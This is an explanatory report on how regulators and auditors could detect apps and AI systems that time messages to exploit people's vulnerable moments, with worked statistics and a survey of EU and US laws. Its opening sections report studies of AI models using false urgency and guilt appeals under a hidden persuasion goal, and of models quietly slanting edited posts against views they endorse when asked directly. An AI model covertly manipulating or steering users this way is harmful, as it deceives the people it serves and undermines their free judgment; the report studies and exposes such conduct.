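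Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model measures what people do as well as what the model writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read cards with one-sided information. The researchers then measured whether people had changed their minds and would act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

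In the conversations about public policy, the researchers used another language model to detect eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to guilt. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when they told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet Gemini often had similar effects on people in both cases, so the number of cues was a poor guide to its influence.

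Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, possibly because the model used them mainly on people who were already resisting.

Each participant gave an opinion before and after talking to the model, all in a single session. The researchers didn't vary when the session took place, so their results can't show whether the same conversation would have had more effect late at night or after an argument. Akbulut and colleagues suggest future work could cover companionship and personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people. Testing those would be ethically difficult, but researchers could start by inviting people to the same conversation at a randomly assigned time, either morning or evening.

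### How comparing texts can reveal subtle influence

Reviewers of content can detect influence that no single message would reveal. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to turn people's arguments into social media posts or to improve existing posts. They told the models to preserve the meaning, then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and measured the shift:

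bias = score of the AI's version − score of the original

If a mildly favourable post scores 0.70 and the edited version scores 0.78, the bias is 0.08. A reader would probably attribute such a small change to livelier writing. But when the researchers averaged over many posts on the same topic, they found the models consistently pushed opinions in particular directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. Their main analysis included only edits that stayed on the original side of the issue, so a reviewer who looked only for reversed opinions would have found nothing wrong.

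Asking the models for their own opinions wouldn't have been enough either, because they spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly but tended to slant posts against it when editing them.

The researchers also recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to posts. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced this difference to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary", according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*.

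These comparisons work because the researchers have the original post and can see what the AI changed. But there is no record of when an 11 pm notification would have arrived if the system had ignored the person's state.

The table compares what each group of reviewers had to work with, going by their published accounts.

| Review | Text | Recipient | Delivery time | Person's state | Occasions when nothing was sent |
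|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audits of recommender rules | Descriptions, settings and some recommendations | Not followed individually | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bits of Freedom's Snapchat test | Yes | Test user | Compared by week | App use only | Silence visible, but not the decisions behind it |
| *DarkBench* | Yes | None | Not varied | Only what the prompt contains | No |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Yes | Participants | Manipulation at fixed points | Not recorded | Replies without scripted manipulation |
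| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Participants | Not varied | Opinion beforehand | No |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Original and edited versions | None | Not varied | Not recorded | No |

### What a content audit can catch

False urgency is often easy to check. If a shop sends "Last chance, ends tonight" every evening, a reviewer can tell from a few days of messages that it isn't true. Bits of Freedom found that Snapchat had wrongly labelled some notifications as time-sensitive. On iPhones, that label can let a notification through when the owner has silenced most others, so a false label can also affect when a message reaches someone.

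Some wording reveals what the sender knows. "Can't sleep? Come and see what's new" suggests that the app has detected that someone is awake late, or at least that the company wants to reach people who are. A reviewer who sees the message can ask what triggers it.

Templates can be even better evidence. If a betting company has a template that begins "Sorry about tonight's losses", someone must have planned to send it after losses. Reviewers are much more likely to find it in a full list of templates than in a sample of sent messages. EY tested 30 cases in one of its checks on Google. If one message in 1,000 used the template, a random sample of that size would have a 3% chance of including it.

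A company that expects such a review can change the wording and keep the timing. It can shorten "Sorry about tonight's losses, here's £10 to bet with" to "Here's £10 to bet with" and still send it after losses. The new message may well be less manipulative because it doesn't play on the loss, but the reviewer can no longer tell from the wording that the company sent it after one.

### What remains invisible

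Adding delivery times to the messages would help an auditor notice some problems, such as a children's app that sends notifications after midnight, but it wouldn't be enough to detect timing that depends on a person's state.

Suppose an app sends each user two notifications a week, always at 11 pm and with approved wording. One version picks the nights at random, while another picks nights when the user has been scrolling since nine without settling on anything. Both send the same messages to the same people, so an auditor with the text, recipients and delivery times could not tell them apart without also knowing how each user had spent the evenings with a notification and the evenings without one.

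Sometimes the company has that information in another database. A betting company records its customers' losses, so an auditor with access to those records could match them with the times of its offers. In other cases, nobody has recorded the state, because the software responds only to signs of it, such as scrolling. If the company deletes the scrolling data soon after each decision, even its own engineers may be unable to work out why a notification went out on Tuesday instead of Wednesday.

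## How a delivery log can be tested for timing influence

Researchers can sometimes detect deliberate timing without knowing the reason for any single decision, if they can compare many decisions with what was happening at the time. The best precedent is a study of military attacks, *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (Durante and Zhuravskaya, 2015), which tested whether Israel tended to attack Palestinians when American television was about to be busy with other news.

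### Attacks and the American news calendar

There was already some reason to suspect this. In 2002, Moshe Ya'alon, who was about to become Israel's military chief of staff, said, "We schedule helicopter operations for after dark so they cannot be photographed easily."

The researchers used a human rights group's records of deadly attacks by each side from September 2000 to November 2011. To measure how distracted American viewers were, they added up the length of the top three stories on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC, excluding any about Israel or Palestine. Each bulletin lasts half an hour, so long lead stories leave less room for the conflict.

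Israeli attacks were more common on the day before a heavy news day. But something else, such as a turn in the Iraq war, could have affected both the attacks and the news. The researchers therefore also looked at predictable events that fill the news, such as American elections, presidential inaugurations and the football World Cup. They left out State of the Union addresses and party conventions, where politicians often discuss the conflict.

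Israel attacked on 53.2% of days linked to these events and 38.7% of other days, according to Zhuravskaya's *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (2017). The gap was 11 percentage points after controlling for the year, month, weekday and recent Palestinian attacks. Palestinian attacks did not follow this pattern.

Two further checks make a coincidence less likely. Deadly disasters in the United States also filled the news, but Israeli attacks were no more common around them, presumably because nobody can plan an attack to coincide with a disaster. The news also didn't affect the timing of targeted killings, which the Israeli army considers too urgent to postpone. The main weakness is that only 159 days were linked to major events, and many of them probably belong to just three World Cups, so they provide much less independent evidence than 159 separate events would.

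The study needed a record of the attacks, an outside measure of attention and a baseline that included days without attacks. Without the baseline, the share of Israeli attack days linked to a major event would be easy to misread because it looks very low. By my rough arithmetic, it was about 5%, compared with about 4% of all days.

Durante and Zhuravskaya couldn't tell whether Israel moved attacks to busier news days or cancelled some of those planned for quiet ones. If it only moved them, their model predicts about 12 days with attacks a month, however heavy the news. If it cancelled some, the model predicts 7 in a month of light news and 18 in a month of heavy news. The study also didn't measure whether the timing changed American opinion. It found that the networks gave the conflict less time when other news was heavy, though that doesn't necessarily mean less criticism.

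### Four views of the same mailing

A similar comparison works for the invented shopping app from the first section, which has 5,000 decision points, 1,000 of them at vulnerable moments, and sends 1,000 identical offers. Suppose the app runs ten hours a day and vulnerable moments are equally common in every hour.

| What the auditor has | Blind mailing | Timed mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 identical offers | 1,000 identical offers |
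| Texts and clock times | 100 offers in each hour of the day | 100 offers in each hour of the day |
| Sent offers and the customer's state | 20% went to vulnerable customers | 80% went to vulnerable customers |
| Full delivery log | Offers at 20% of vulnerable moments and 20% of others | Offers at 80% of vulnerable moments and 5% of others |

Clock times don't help distinguish the two mailings here because each hour has 100 vulnerable decision points and 400 others. Each hour, the timed mailing sends 80 offers at vulnerable points and 20 at the others, for the same total of 100 as the blind mailing.

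If half of the vulnerable moments fell in the last two hours of the day, the timed mailing would send about 212 offers an hour during those two hours and 72 an hour earlier in the day. An auditor would notice the late peak, but a company that preferred evenings for all its customers could produce the same peak.

An auditor with only the sent offers and the customers' states could use an outside survey to find out how common the vulnerable state is. If the survey found that customers were vulnerable 20% of the time, the auditor could work out how much more often the app sends offers at vulnerable moments:

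ratio of sending rates = (80 / 20) ÷ (20 / 80) = 16

The first fraction is the ratio of vulnerable to other moments among the offers, and the second is the same ratio among all decision points. The full log gives the same answer, since 80% is 16 times 5%.

### A policy too subtle for one customer to notice

A real system might favour vulnerable moments only slightly. Suppose the app sends offers at 24% of vulnerable decision points and 19% of the others. It still sends 1,000 offers, but purchases rise from 36 to about 39. To check whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor can divide it by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance:

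z = (24% − 19%) / √[20% × 80% × (1/1,000 + 1/4,000)] ≈ 3.5

A blind mailing would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about once in 2,500 audits.

A single customer with 50 decision points could not detect the timing influence from her own log. If ten of those points were vulnerable moments, she would get an average of 2.4 offers at those moments, compared with 2 under a schedule that ignored vulnerability, and z would be about 0.35. An audit needs data from many customers to detect a policy that affects each of them this little.

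In a very large log, by contrast, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant. With 50 million decision points, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would give a z of about 7, but at the example's response rates it would cause only about one extra purchase for every 16,000 offers. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a gap matters, rather than object to any gap that chance can't explain.

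Pooling decision points from different customers can also produce a gap when the timing is random. Suppose half the decision points belong to heavy users, who are vulnerable at 30% of their decision points and receive offers at a randomly chosen 30%. The other half belong to light users, for whom both figures are 10%. The combined log shows offers at 25% of vulnerable decision points and about 19% of the others, a larger gap than the subtle policy produced.

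The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing each customer's vulnerable moments with the same customer's other moments. In this example, the gap would disappear. The company may still need to explain why it sends more offers to people who are often vulnerable, but that concerns how much it sends and to whom, not when.

### When a gap is harmless

A system can have good reasons to time its messages according to someone's state. A stress app should send breathing exercises more often when people are stressed, and any app should avoid distracting drivers. A shop that protected its customers might send offers at 5% of vulnerable moments and 24% of others. An auditor who looked only for a difference in sending rates would flag all of these, so it also matters whether the rate rises or falls and what the messages say.

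A gap can also arise because the app responds to something else that varies with the person's state. Suppose the app sends an offer whenever the phone is in use. People who can't sleep pick up their phones, so the phone is in use at 40% of vulnerable moments and 15% of others. The log would show a gap of 25 percentage points. If the auditor looked only at moments when the phone was in use, the gap would disappear, because the app sends an offer at all of them.

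That would be good evidence that the app was responding to phone use rather than mood. But customers would still get 400 offers while in a vulnerable state, compared with 200 under the blind mailing, and would make 52 purchases instead of 36. An auditor should adjust for phone use when determining what the company was aiming at, but not when measuring what happened to customers.

Even a large gap in sending rates doesn't show that timing changed anyone's behaviour, because customers may respond equally often in every state. To find an effect, the auditor has to look at outcomes, which are easier to misread.

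### The hungry judges

A dispute about Israeli parole hearings shows how a schedule can look like an effect of timing. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges, mostly on parole requests. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end.

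Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges got tired of making decisions and fell back on the easiest one, which was to keep the prisoner where he was. This explanation requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. They argued that the two were unrelated because the order depended mostly on when lawyers arrived, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case.

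Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and disputed this. They said that prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session and were less likely to succeed anyway. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they allowed for legal representation. But *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they didn't report whether the decline was as steep.

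Glöckner found a less obvious problem. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, and unfavourable ones took 5.2. If a judge avoids starting cases that look too long to finish before lunch, the last cases in a session will mostly be short, and therefore mostly refusals.

In one of Glöckner's simulations, 36% of requests deserve to succeed and tiredness has no effect. With five minutes left in the session, 12% of the successful cases would be short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unsuccessful ones. The success rate among cases that fit is then:

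(36% × 12%) / (36% × 12% + 64% × 46%) ≈ 13%

The judge decides every case correctly, yet the success rate falls from 36% to 13% as the break approaches.

This probably doesn't explain the whole decline. It requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, which the hearings may not have allowed. Glöckner estimates that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, but acknowledges that it can't easily explain why the first cases of the day did so well.

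Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole setting again with new colleagues and newly collected data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 804 rulings, the success rate fell from about 60% to 30%, roughly half the original drop. Prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for this in several ways. Later cases were also about as long as earlier ones, which is evidence against Glöckner's explanation.

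Meier and colleagues also shuffled the order of the cases 500 times and found that the real order predicted rulings much better than the shuffled ones. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out scheduling, because shuffling would remove a scheduling pattern as well as an effect of tiredness. The order of cases probably did affect rulings, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

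An app's log can mislead in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 customers are keen and have a 50% chance of buying after any offer, while the other 80 have a 1% chance. The app sends up to three offers a day and stops when someone buys. Of those who get the first offer, 10.8% buy, compared with 6.5% for the second and 3.9% for the third. Morning offers look far more effective than evening ones only because many keen customers have already bought by evening.

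### Sending some messages at random moments

A company can avoid these problems by delivering a small share of its messages at random times. The system decides to send a message and picks a time as usual. For some messages, chosen by lottery, it then replaces that time with a random one in the period when the message is still valid, such as between 5 and 9 pm for a dinner offer. The lottery doesn't change how many messages people get or what the messages say, so if people behave differently after the randomly timed messages than after the others, the difference is a timing effect.

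The auditor should count purchases up to the same deadline for both groups, such as the end of the following day, so that a purchase made sooner isn't mistaken for an additional one. Messages should also stay in the group the lottery assigned them to, even if the system never finds a good moment to send them, because moving them caused the problem with Ally+'s leftover greetings.

This test doesn't require data on the customer's state. If offers sent at the system's chosen moments bring 84 purchases per thousand and offers sent at random moments bring 36, the timing leverage is 2.3, whether the system is exploiting loneliness, payday or moments when people are holding their phones. The auditor would need data on the customer's state only to find out which of these it was.

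The random test needs far more messages when the effect is small. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 84 and 36 purchases per thousand, the auditor needs about 380 offers in each group. For the subtle policy, with 39 purchases instead of 36, the auditor needs about 55,000 in each group. With the full log, the auditor would have the same chance of detecting that policy's tendency to choose vulnerable moments after only about 3,100 decision points. A sensible auditor could therefore check the log first, then use the random test to find out whether that tendency affects purchases.

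Tests of Ally+ and the Kilkari phone service have already compared chosen times with random ones, but the systems' own researchers designed these tests, which measured replies and answered calls. Using such a comparison to audit a commercial system for exploitation is still a proposal. The test shouldn't send messages at unsafe moments, such as while someone is driving. If it avoids those, it would expose customers to less of the suspected harm than the timed mailing does, because 20% of the randomly timed offers would reach them in a vulnerable state, compared with 80% of the timed ones.

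### Reusing recorded probabilities

If nobody can run a new experiment, an auditor may be able to learn from past decisions about when to send messages, if those decisions involved chance. Some systems send a message with, say, 80% probability in one situation and 5% in another. If the log includes those probabilities, the auditor can estimate what a different timing policy would have achieved.

The method is inverse-probability weighting, which Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, describe as a general tool for estimating effects. It gives more weight to events that were unlikely to happen and less to those that were likely. To imitate a blind mailing that sends offers at 20% of all decision points, each offer gets this weight:

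weight = 20% / recorded probability of sending

Offers at vulnerable moments get a weight of 20 / 80, or 0.25, and the others get 20 / 5, or 4. The timed mailing's 80 purchases at vulnerable moments then count as 20, and its 4 other purchases count as 16. The total is 36, the number of purchases the blind mailing would have produced if it had been sent.

A real estimate would be much less precise, because 16 of those 36 purchases come from four customers, and one more purchase at an ordinary moment would raise the total by 4. The 95% interval runs from about 20 to 52 purchases, so the leverage could be from 1.6 to 4.2.

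The calculation also assumes that one offer doesn't change how people respond to the next. To allow for habituation, the auditor would have to weight each whole sequence of decisions by the product of the individual weights. Ten unlikely decisions in a row, each with a weight of 4, would give a single customer a weight of about a million.

The method fails if the system never sends messages in some situations. A rule that sends an offer only when a score passes a threshold leaves no evidence of what would have happened if offers had also been sent below it. It therefore matters that LinkedIn had its system make some decisions at random for a small share of users. Bidargaddi and colleagues explain that JOOL's random decisions were likewise a routine part of improving its product. There seems to be no published case of an outside auditor using recorded probabilities to look for exploitative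 timing.

If the log doesn't include the probabilities, the auditor can estimate them from whatever the company recorded about each moment. But an unrecorded factor, such as a customer having just searched for the product, could make both an offer and a purchase more likely. Švihrová and colleagues recommend checking how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the result. One measure, the E-value, is easy to calculate from a ratio R between two response rates:

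E-value = R + √[R × (R − 1)]

The timed mailing's ratio of 2.3 gives an E-value of about 4.1. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if it were associated with at least a fourfold increase in both the chance of being in the timed group and the chance of buying. For the subtle policy, with a ratio of 1.09, a 1.4-fold increase in each would be enough, so a log without recorded probabilities could hardly show whether timing caused the difference.

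### Filling the gaps in a log

Most companies don't record whether their customers are lonely or upset, so an auditor could ask volunteers to rate their mood several times a day and then match the ratings to the delivery log. The depression app described earlier collected six such surveys a day, but matching surveys to a commercial company's log is still only a proposal. The ratings would have to come before each timing decision, because a message can itself change someone's mood.

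The auditor could instead use a proxy, such as phone use after midnight, but errors in the proxy make targeting harder to detect. Suppose it flags 1,000 decision points as vulnerable and is wrong about half of them. The timed mailing would still stand out, with offers at 42.5% of flagged points and 14.4% of the rest. The subtle policy's gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to about 2, and its z from 3.5 to 1.3. The auditor would need about seven times as many decision points to bring z back to 3.5.

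If a system schedules its own decision points, as Douyin's does, the auditor should divide the number of notifications sent in each state by the hours people spend in that state, rather than by the number of decision points.

A log that links notifications to people's moods would be highly sensitive, and a company could use it for the targeting that the auditor wants to detect. The auditor may not need a copy, though. The basic test uses only four totals: the numbers of decision points with and without a message in each state. Software on the company's servers could also compare each person's moments with one another before releasing any results. In a partial precedent, JOOL's outside researchers worked with anonymous data that stayed on the company's servers and left out what users had typed into the app.

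This arrangement protects customers but leaves the company in control of the evidence. The company could omit awkward decisions from the log or label customers' states in a way that hides the targeting. To check for omissions, the auditor could compare the log with the notifications that volunteers' phones record. If the company had left out 5% of notifications at random, 60 records from volunteers would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing. For the random-delivery test, the auditor could run the lottery so that the company couldn't choose which messages to move.

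Volunteers' phones can't show when the system evaluated a possible notification and didn't send it. An auditor could check those decisions by rerunning a sample of them with the same software, settings and data, then comparing the results with the log. The company would have to keep the scrolling, location or betting records used in each decision, including records its customers might prefer it to delete.

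## Laws that restrict when messages may be sent

An auditor who tests a delivery log needs the company's records and often an experiment. Lawmakers have mostly preferred rules that anyone can check with a clock, such as a ban on sending teenagers notifications after midnight. A good test of any timing rule is whether it covers an app that sends truthful, approved messages at 9 pm, but only on nights when its software detects signs that the person is upset.

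| Approach | Example | What an enforcer has to show | Effect on the 9 pm app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rule | No notifications to minors from midnight to 6 am | Time of delivery and age of the user | None |
| Design rule | No features likely to encourage compulsive use | The feature's likely effect | Possible, mainly for minors |
| Manipulation rule | No manipulation that causes significant harm | The technique, its effect on decisions, and the harm | Possible, but hard to prove |
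| Required message | A reminder every three hours | Whether the reminder arrived | None |
| Batching by the phone | Delivery only at 8 am, 1 pm and 6 pm | Nothing about the sender | The message waits until 8 am |

### Rules based on the clock

California's SB 976, a 2024 law, bars social media services with "addictive" feeds from sending minors notifications between midnight and 6 am, or during school hours, unless a parent agrees. A federal judge blocked these limits on 31 December 2024, partly because they did not apply to other senders. The sports site ESPN could have notified a teenager at 1 am that their team had won a championship, while Facebook could not. In September 2025, an appeals court let most of the rest of the law stand, including its limits on personalised feeds.

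New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 am unless a parent consents. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after the rules are final.

Other rules block access to the service itself at night. In July 2026, the British government announced a curfew from midnight to 6 am for 16- and 17-year-olds on platforms like Instagram and Facebook, according to AFP's *UK announces social media curfew for older teens* (2026). In an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states, Meta agreed to lock young users out of both apps at midnight and limit their scrolling to two hours a day, according to Euronews' *No more doomscrolling till dawn* (2026).

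Ireland, which is leading the EU member states' negotiations on the KIDS Act, has proposed the longest closure. The European Commission proposed the Act, a child-safety law, in September 2026, and its version only required companies to take night hours into account. *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (Meineck, 2026) describes the Irish draft, under which social media and video platforms would have to shut for at least eight hours in a row each night to anyone who hasn't proved they are over 18.

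Laws that ban messages at certain hours are easy to enforce. A parent can show that a notification arrived at 12:20 am, and nobody has to argue about whether it was manipulative, because preventing lost sleep is enough to justify the rule.

But these laws do little about timing that depends on a person's state. Suppose the invented shopping app ran around the clock, and a law banned messages during hours that contained 1,000 of its 5,000 decision points, including 300 of the 1,000 vulnerable ones. If the app still sent 1,000 offers and still used 80% of the remaining vulnerable moments, it would send 560 offers at vulnerable moments and 440 at others. It would get about 65 purchases instead of 84. Sending 1,000 offers in the permitted hours without regard to vulnerability would bring 34, so the timing leverage would fall only from 2.3 to 1.9.

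A rule based on the time of day can also shift messages to other awkward moments. A queue like LinkedIn's could hold the night's notifications and release them all at 6 am. A company whose app closes at midnight has a reason to send its most tempting notification at 11:30 pm.

### Rules about addictive design

The Commission has treated notifications as part of a wider problem it calls addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, 2026). In July, it reached the same preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. It said that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks to users' well-being, "including minors and vulnerable adults" (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*).

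A company could respond to such findings by sending fewer notifications while still favouring nights when people are upset. The criticism of Meta's risk assessment may be more useful against the 9 pm app. If the Commission can fault a company for not examining risks to vulnerable adults, it could presumably fault one for never checking whether its notifications tend to reach people in distress. Managers would then gain nothing by not checking.

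The KIDS Act would set more specific rules. Article 9 would bar social media and video platforms from being designed or operated in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. One of its examples is notifications designed to pull minors back to the service (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Because a likely effect is enough, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended it. The rules would apply by default unless the company has established that a user is over 18, so they would also protect some adults.

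Article 10 comes closer to addressing a person's state. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, explains that recommender systems must not exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention. By default, they also could not base recommendations on implicit signals from a minor's behaviour, such as how long the minor watched a video.

If regulators applied that second rule to notifications, a timing policy would lose most of the data it needs. Software that can't use scrolling, viewing time or past responses has little way to detect when a user is having a bad night. But the article covers recommendations, and a company could argue that a component doesn't recommend anything if it only chooses when to notify a user about a video that another component picked.

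Ireland wants to add a duty for platforms with recommender systems to test how their safety measures affect young people's safety and mental health, Meineck reports. Platforms would have to use anonymised data and could not build profiles of users' behaviour. The tests could produce some of the evidence that companies have not published. However, a company might say that the ban on profiles prevents a timing audit from comparing each teenager's bad nights with their other nights. The law could avoid this problem by explicitly allowing that comparison on the company's own servers.

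According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, the KIDS Act also covers AI companions and general chatbots, but not messaging services. The Act could therefore cover a prompt to come back if it arrived from a social network, but not if the same prompt arrived through a messaging app.

For adults, the main proposal is the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published in November 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would mostly require companies to let users turn addictive features off. According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business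 models. Of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in.

*欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) recounts press reports that a draft would let adults switch off notifications unrelated to their own activity. This would stop many prompts to watch a popular video, but because the switch filters notifications by subject, an app could still choose when to send the rest. For example, it could hold back "Someone replied to your comment" for six hours and deliver it when the user is lonely, because the reply concerns the user's own activity.

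ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the proposal, argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a ban on encouraging "excessive" use could apply equally to a gripping book. The second point is fair, since nobody has set a number of visits that counts as excessive. But a regulator could judge timing without deciding who is addicted. It could use the random-delivery test to count the extra visits caused by timing, then check whether they come mainly from people in distress.

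### When choosing a moment counts as manipulation

The Digital Fairness Act would also replace the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that Article 3(3) treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice the law protects. A notification that gets someone to watch videos until 2 am could therefore be unfair even if they buy nothing.

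Three other provisions bear on the 9 pm app. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out their wording:

- Article 10 bans traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It applies to any trader with an online interface, and again a likely effect is enough.
- Article 5(3) extends the legal idea of a vulnerable consumer to people in a circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".
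- Article 12 bans ads targeted by profiling if the trader knows the person is a minor or uses sensitive data, such as data on health.

Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstances must be grave, so a recent bereavement might qualify, while a bad night's sleep probably wouldn't. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights group EDRi, says that exhaustion, loneliness and money worries change how people respond to commercial pressure, and most people experience these without any grave misfortune.

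Article 12 wouldn't fill this gap. An app that responds to late-night scrolling may never process anything the law classes as health data, even if such scrolling is a good sign of low mood. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not. The omission is odd, because the introduction to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists online profiling that exploits vulnerabilities among the problems it was meant to tackle.

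Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on either proposal, but Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the technique distorts people's behaviour, appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

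This wording does not require the message to be false, so a harmless message sent at a chosen moment could in principle qualify. Software that learned its timing by itself may still be covered, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude it. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm, and in its February 2025 guidelines the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker wanting it to.

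A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the guidelines, that situation can be temporary, such as heavy debt. Loneliness doesn't count, since anyone can experience it, though exploiting it might still fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is therefore easier to apply to a lender that times offers to a customer's debt crisis than to an app that sends offers when a user is lonely.

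It is hard to prove that timing changed a decision, but a random-delivery test would help. In the shopping example, messages led to 84 purchases when sent at chosen moments and 36 when sent at random ones. At least 48 of the 84 purchases, or 57%, therefore depended on the timing, so timing more likely than not made the difference for any one of the customers who made them. Under the subtle policy, which leads to 39 purchases instead of 36, the test can attribute only about 8% of purchases to timing, so no particular customer could use it to show that timing probably changed their decision.

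The harm must also be significant, and an unneeded dinner or one late night is not significant harm. But the preamble counts harm that builds up over time, so repeated offers to a gambler after losses would be a much stronger case. The preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves, and a company would surely argue that sending offers when customers respond best is one of the most common practices.

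### Reminders that the law requires

Some laws require companies to send messages at certain times. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A New York law requires companies to remind users of any age that the companion isn't human when a conversation lasts three hours or more.

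There seems to be no published trial of these reminders. The closest evidence comes from a gambling study by Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in which an online slot machine began showing a pop-up message after 1,000 games in a row. About nine times as many sessions ended at that point as before, but this was still only about 1% of the sessions that reached it. People who have played 1,000 games or chatted for three hours are probably among the hardest to interrupt.

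Reminders can also backfire. In the experiment on a Chinese video app described earlier, boosting videos that told people to go to sleep was followed by more late-night use. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that most users already know their companion is software, and that reminding them repeatedly could make isolated people feel worse.

A fixed schedule prevents the company from timing the reminder to have the least effect. But the law doesn't control the next message. A companion could follow the reminder with "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the line that kept people chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

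The Digital Fairness Act may add a more promising reminder. Drafts seen by the news agency AFP would have required companies to tell customers when a free trial ends and what continuing will cost (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). This reminder is useful only before the trial ends, and the company profits by not sending it. The rule would need to set a minimum notice period to work, since a reminder at 3 am on the last day would reach most people too late.

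Ireland's draft of the KIDS Act would require companies to send a message that depends on the user's state. If a minor's conversations with a chatbot point to a serious risk, such as suicidal thoughts, the company should keep that information and send the parents an early warning. Meineck points out that this could make things worse for a child whose parents are the problem. The requirement would also make companies build and maintain detectors for vulnerable states, and the law would need to stop companies from using those detectors to decide when to send anything else.

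### Letting the phone choose the moment

A phone can hold notifications and release them in batches at set times. The sender then can't control the minute they arrive, and nobody has to prove what the sender intended.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to spend two weeks getting their notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who got three batches a day reported being more attentive and productive, in a better mood and less stressed than those who got notifications as usual. Hourly batches made little difference. People who got no notifications had few of the benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

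Participants reported the improvement themselves and knew which treatment they were getting, so their expectations may explain part of it. The experiment also covered ordinary notifications from all apps. It didn't test whether batching stops a sender from influencing someone by timing. To test that, researchers would need to measure purchases or visits after the same messages with and without batching.

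Newer studies suggest that people partly offset a reduction in notifications by checking their phones more, though checking at least lets them choose the moment. Liao and Sundar (2022) compared 138 iPhone users and found that those who kept their phones silent picked them up about 98 times a day, compared with 53 for those who used vibration. The study did not assign the settings at random, and people who check constantly may have less need for a sound. In an experiment by Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), people who disabled notifications for a week showed no clear reduction in screen time or in how often they checked.

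Batching would work best against messages timed to short-lived states. With batches at 8 am, 1 pm and 6 pm, the 9 pm app's message arrives the next morning, when the person may have slept and calmed down. Batching would help less with states that last for days. A betting company could still send a customer an offer after a disastrous weekend of betting, and it would arrive on Monday at 8 am.

Delay is the obvious cost. On that schedule, a message sent at a random time of day waits five hours on average, compared with half an hour for hourly batches:

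average wait = (5² + 5² + 14²) / (2 × 24) ≈ 5.1 hours

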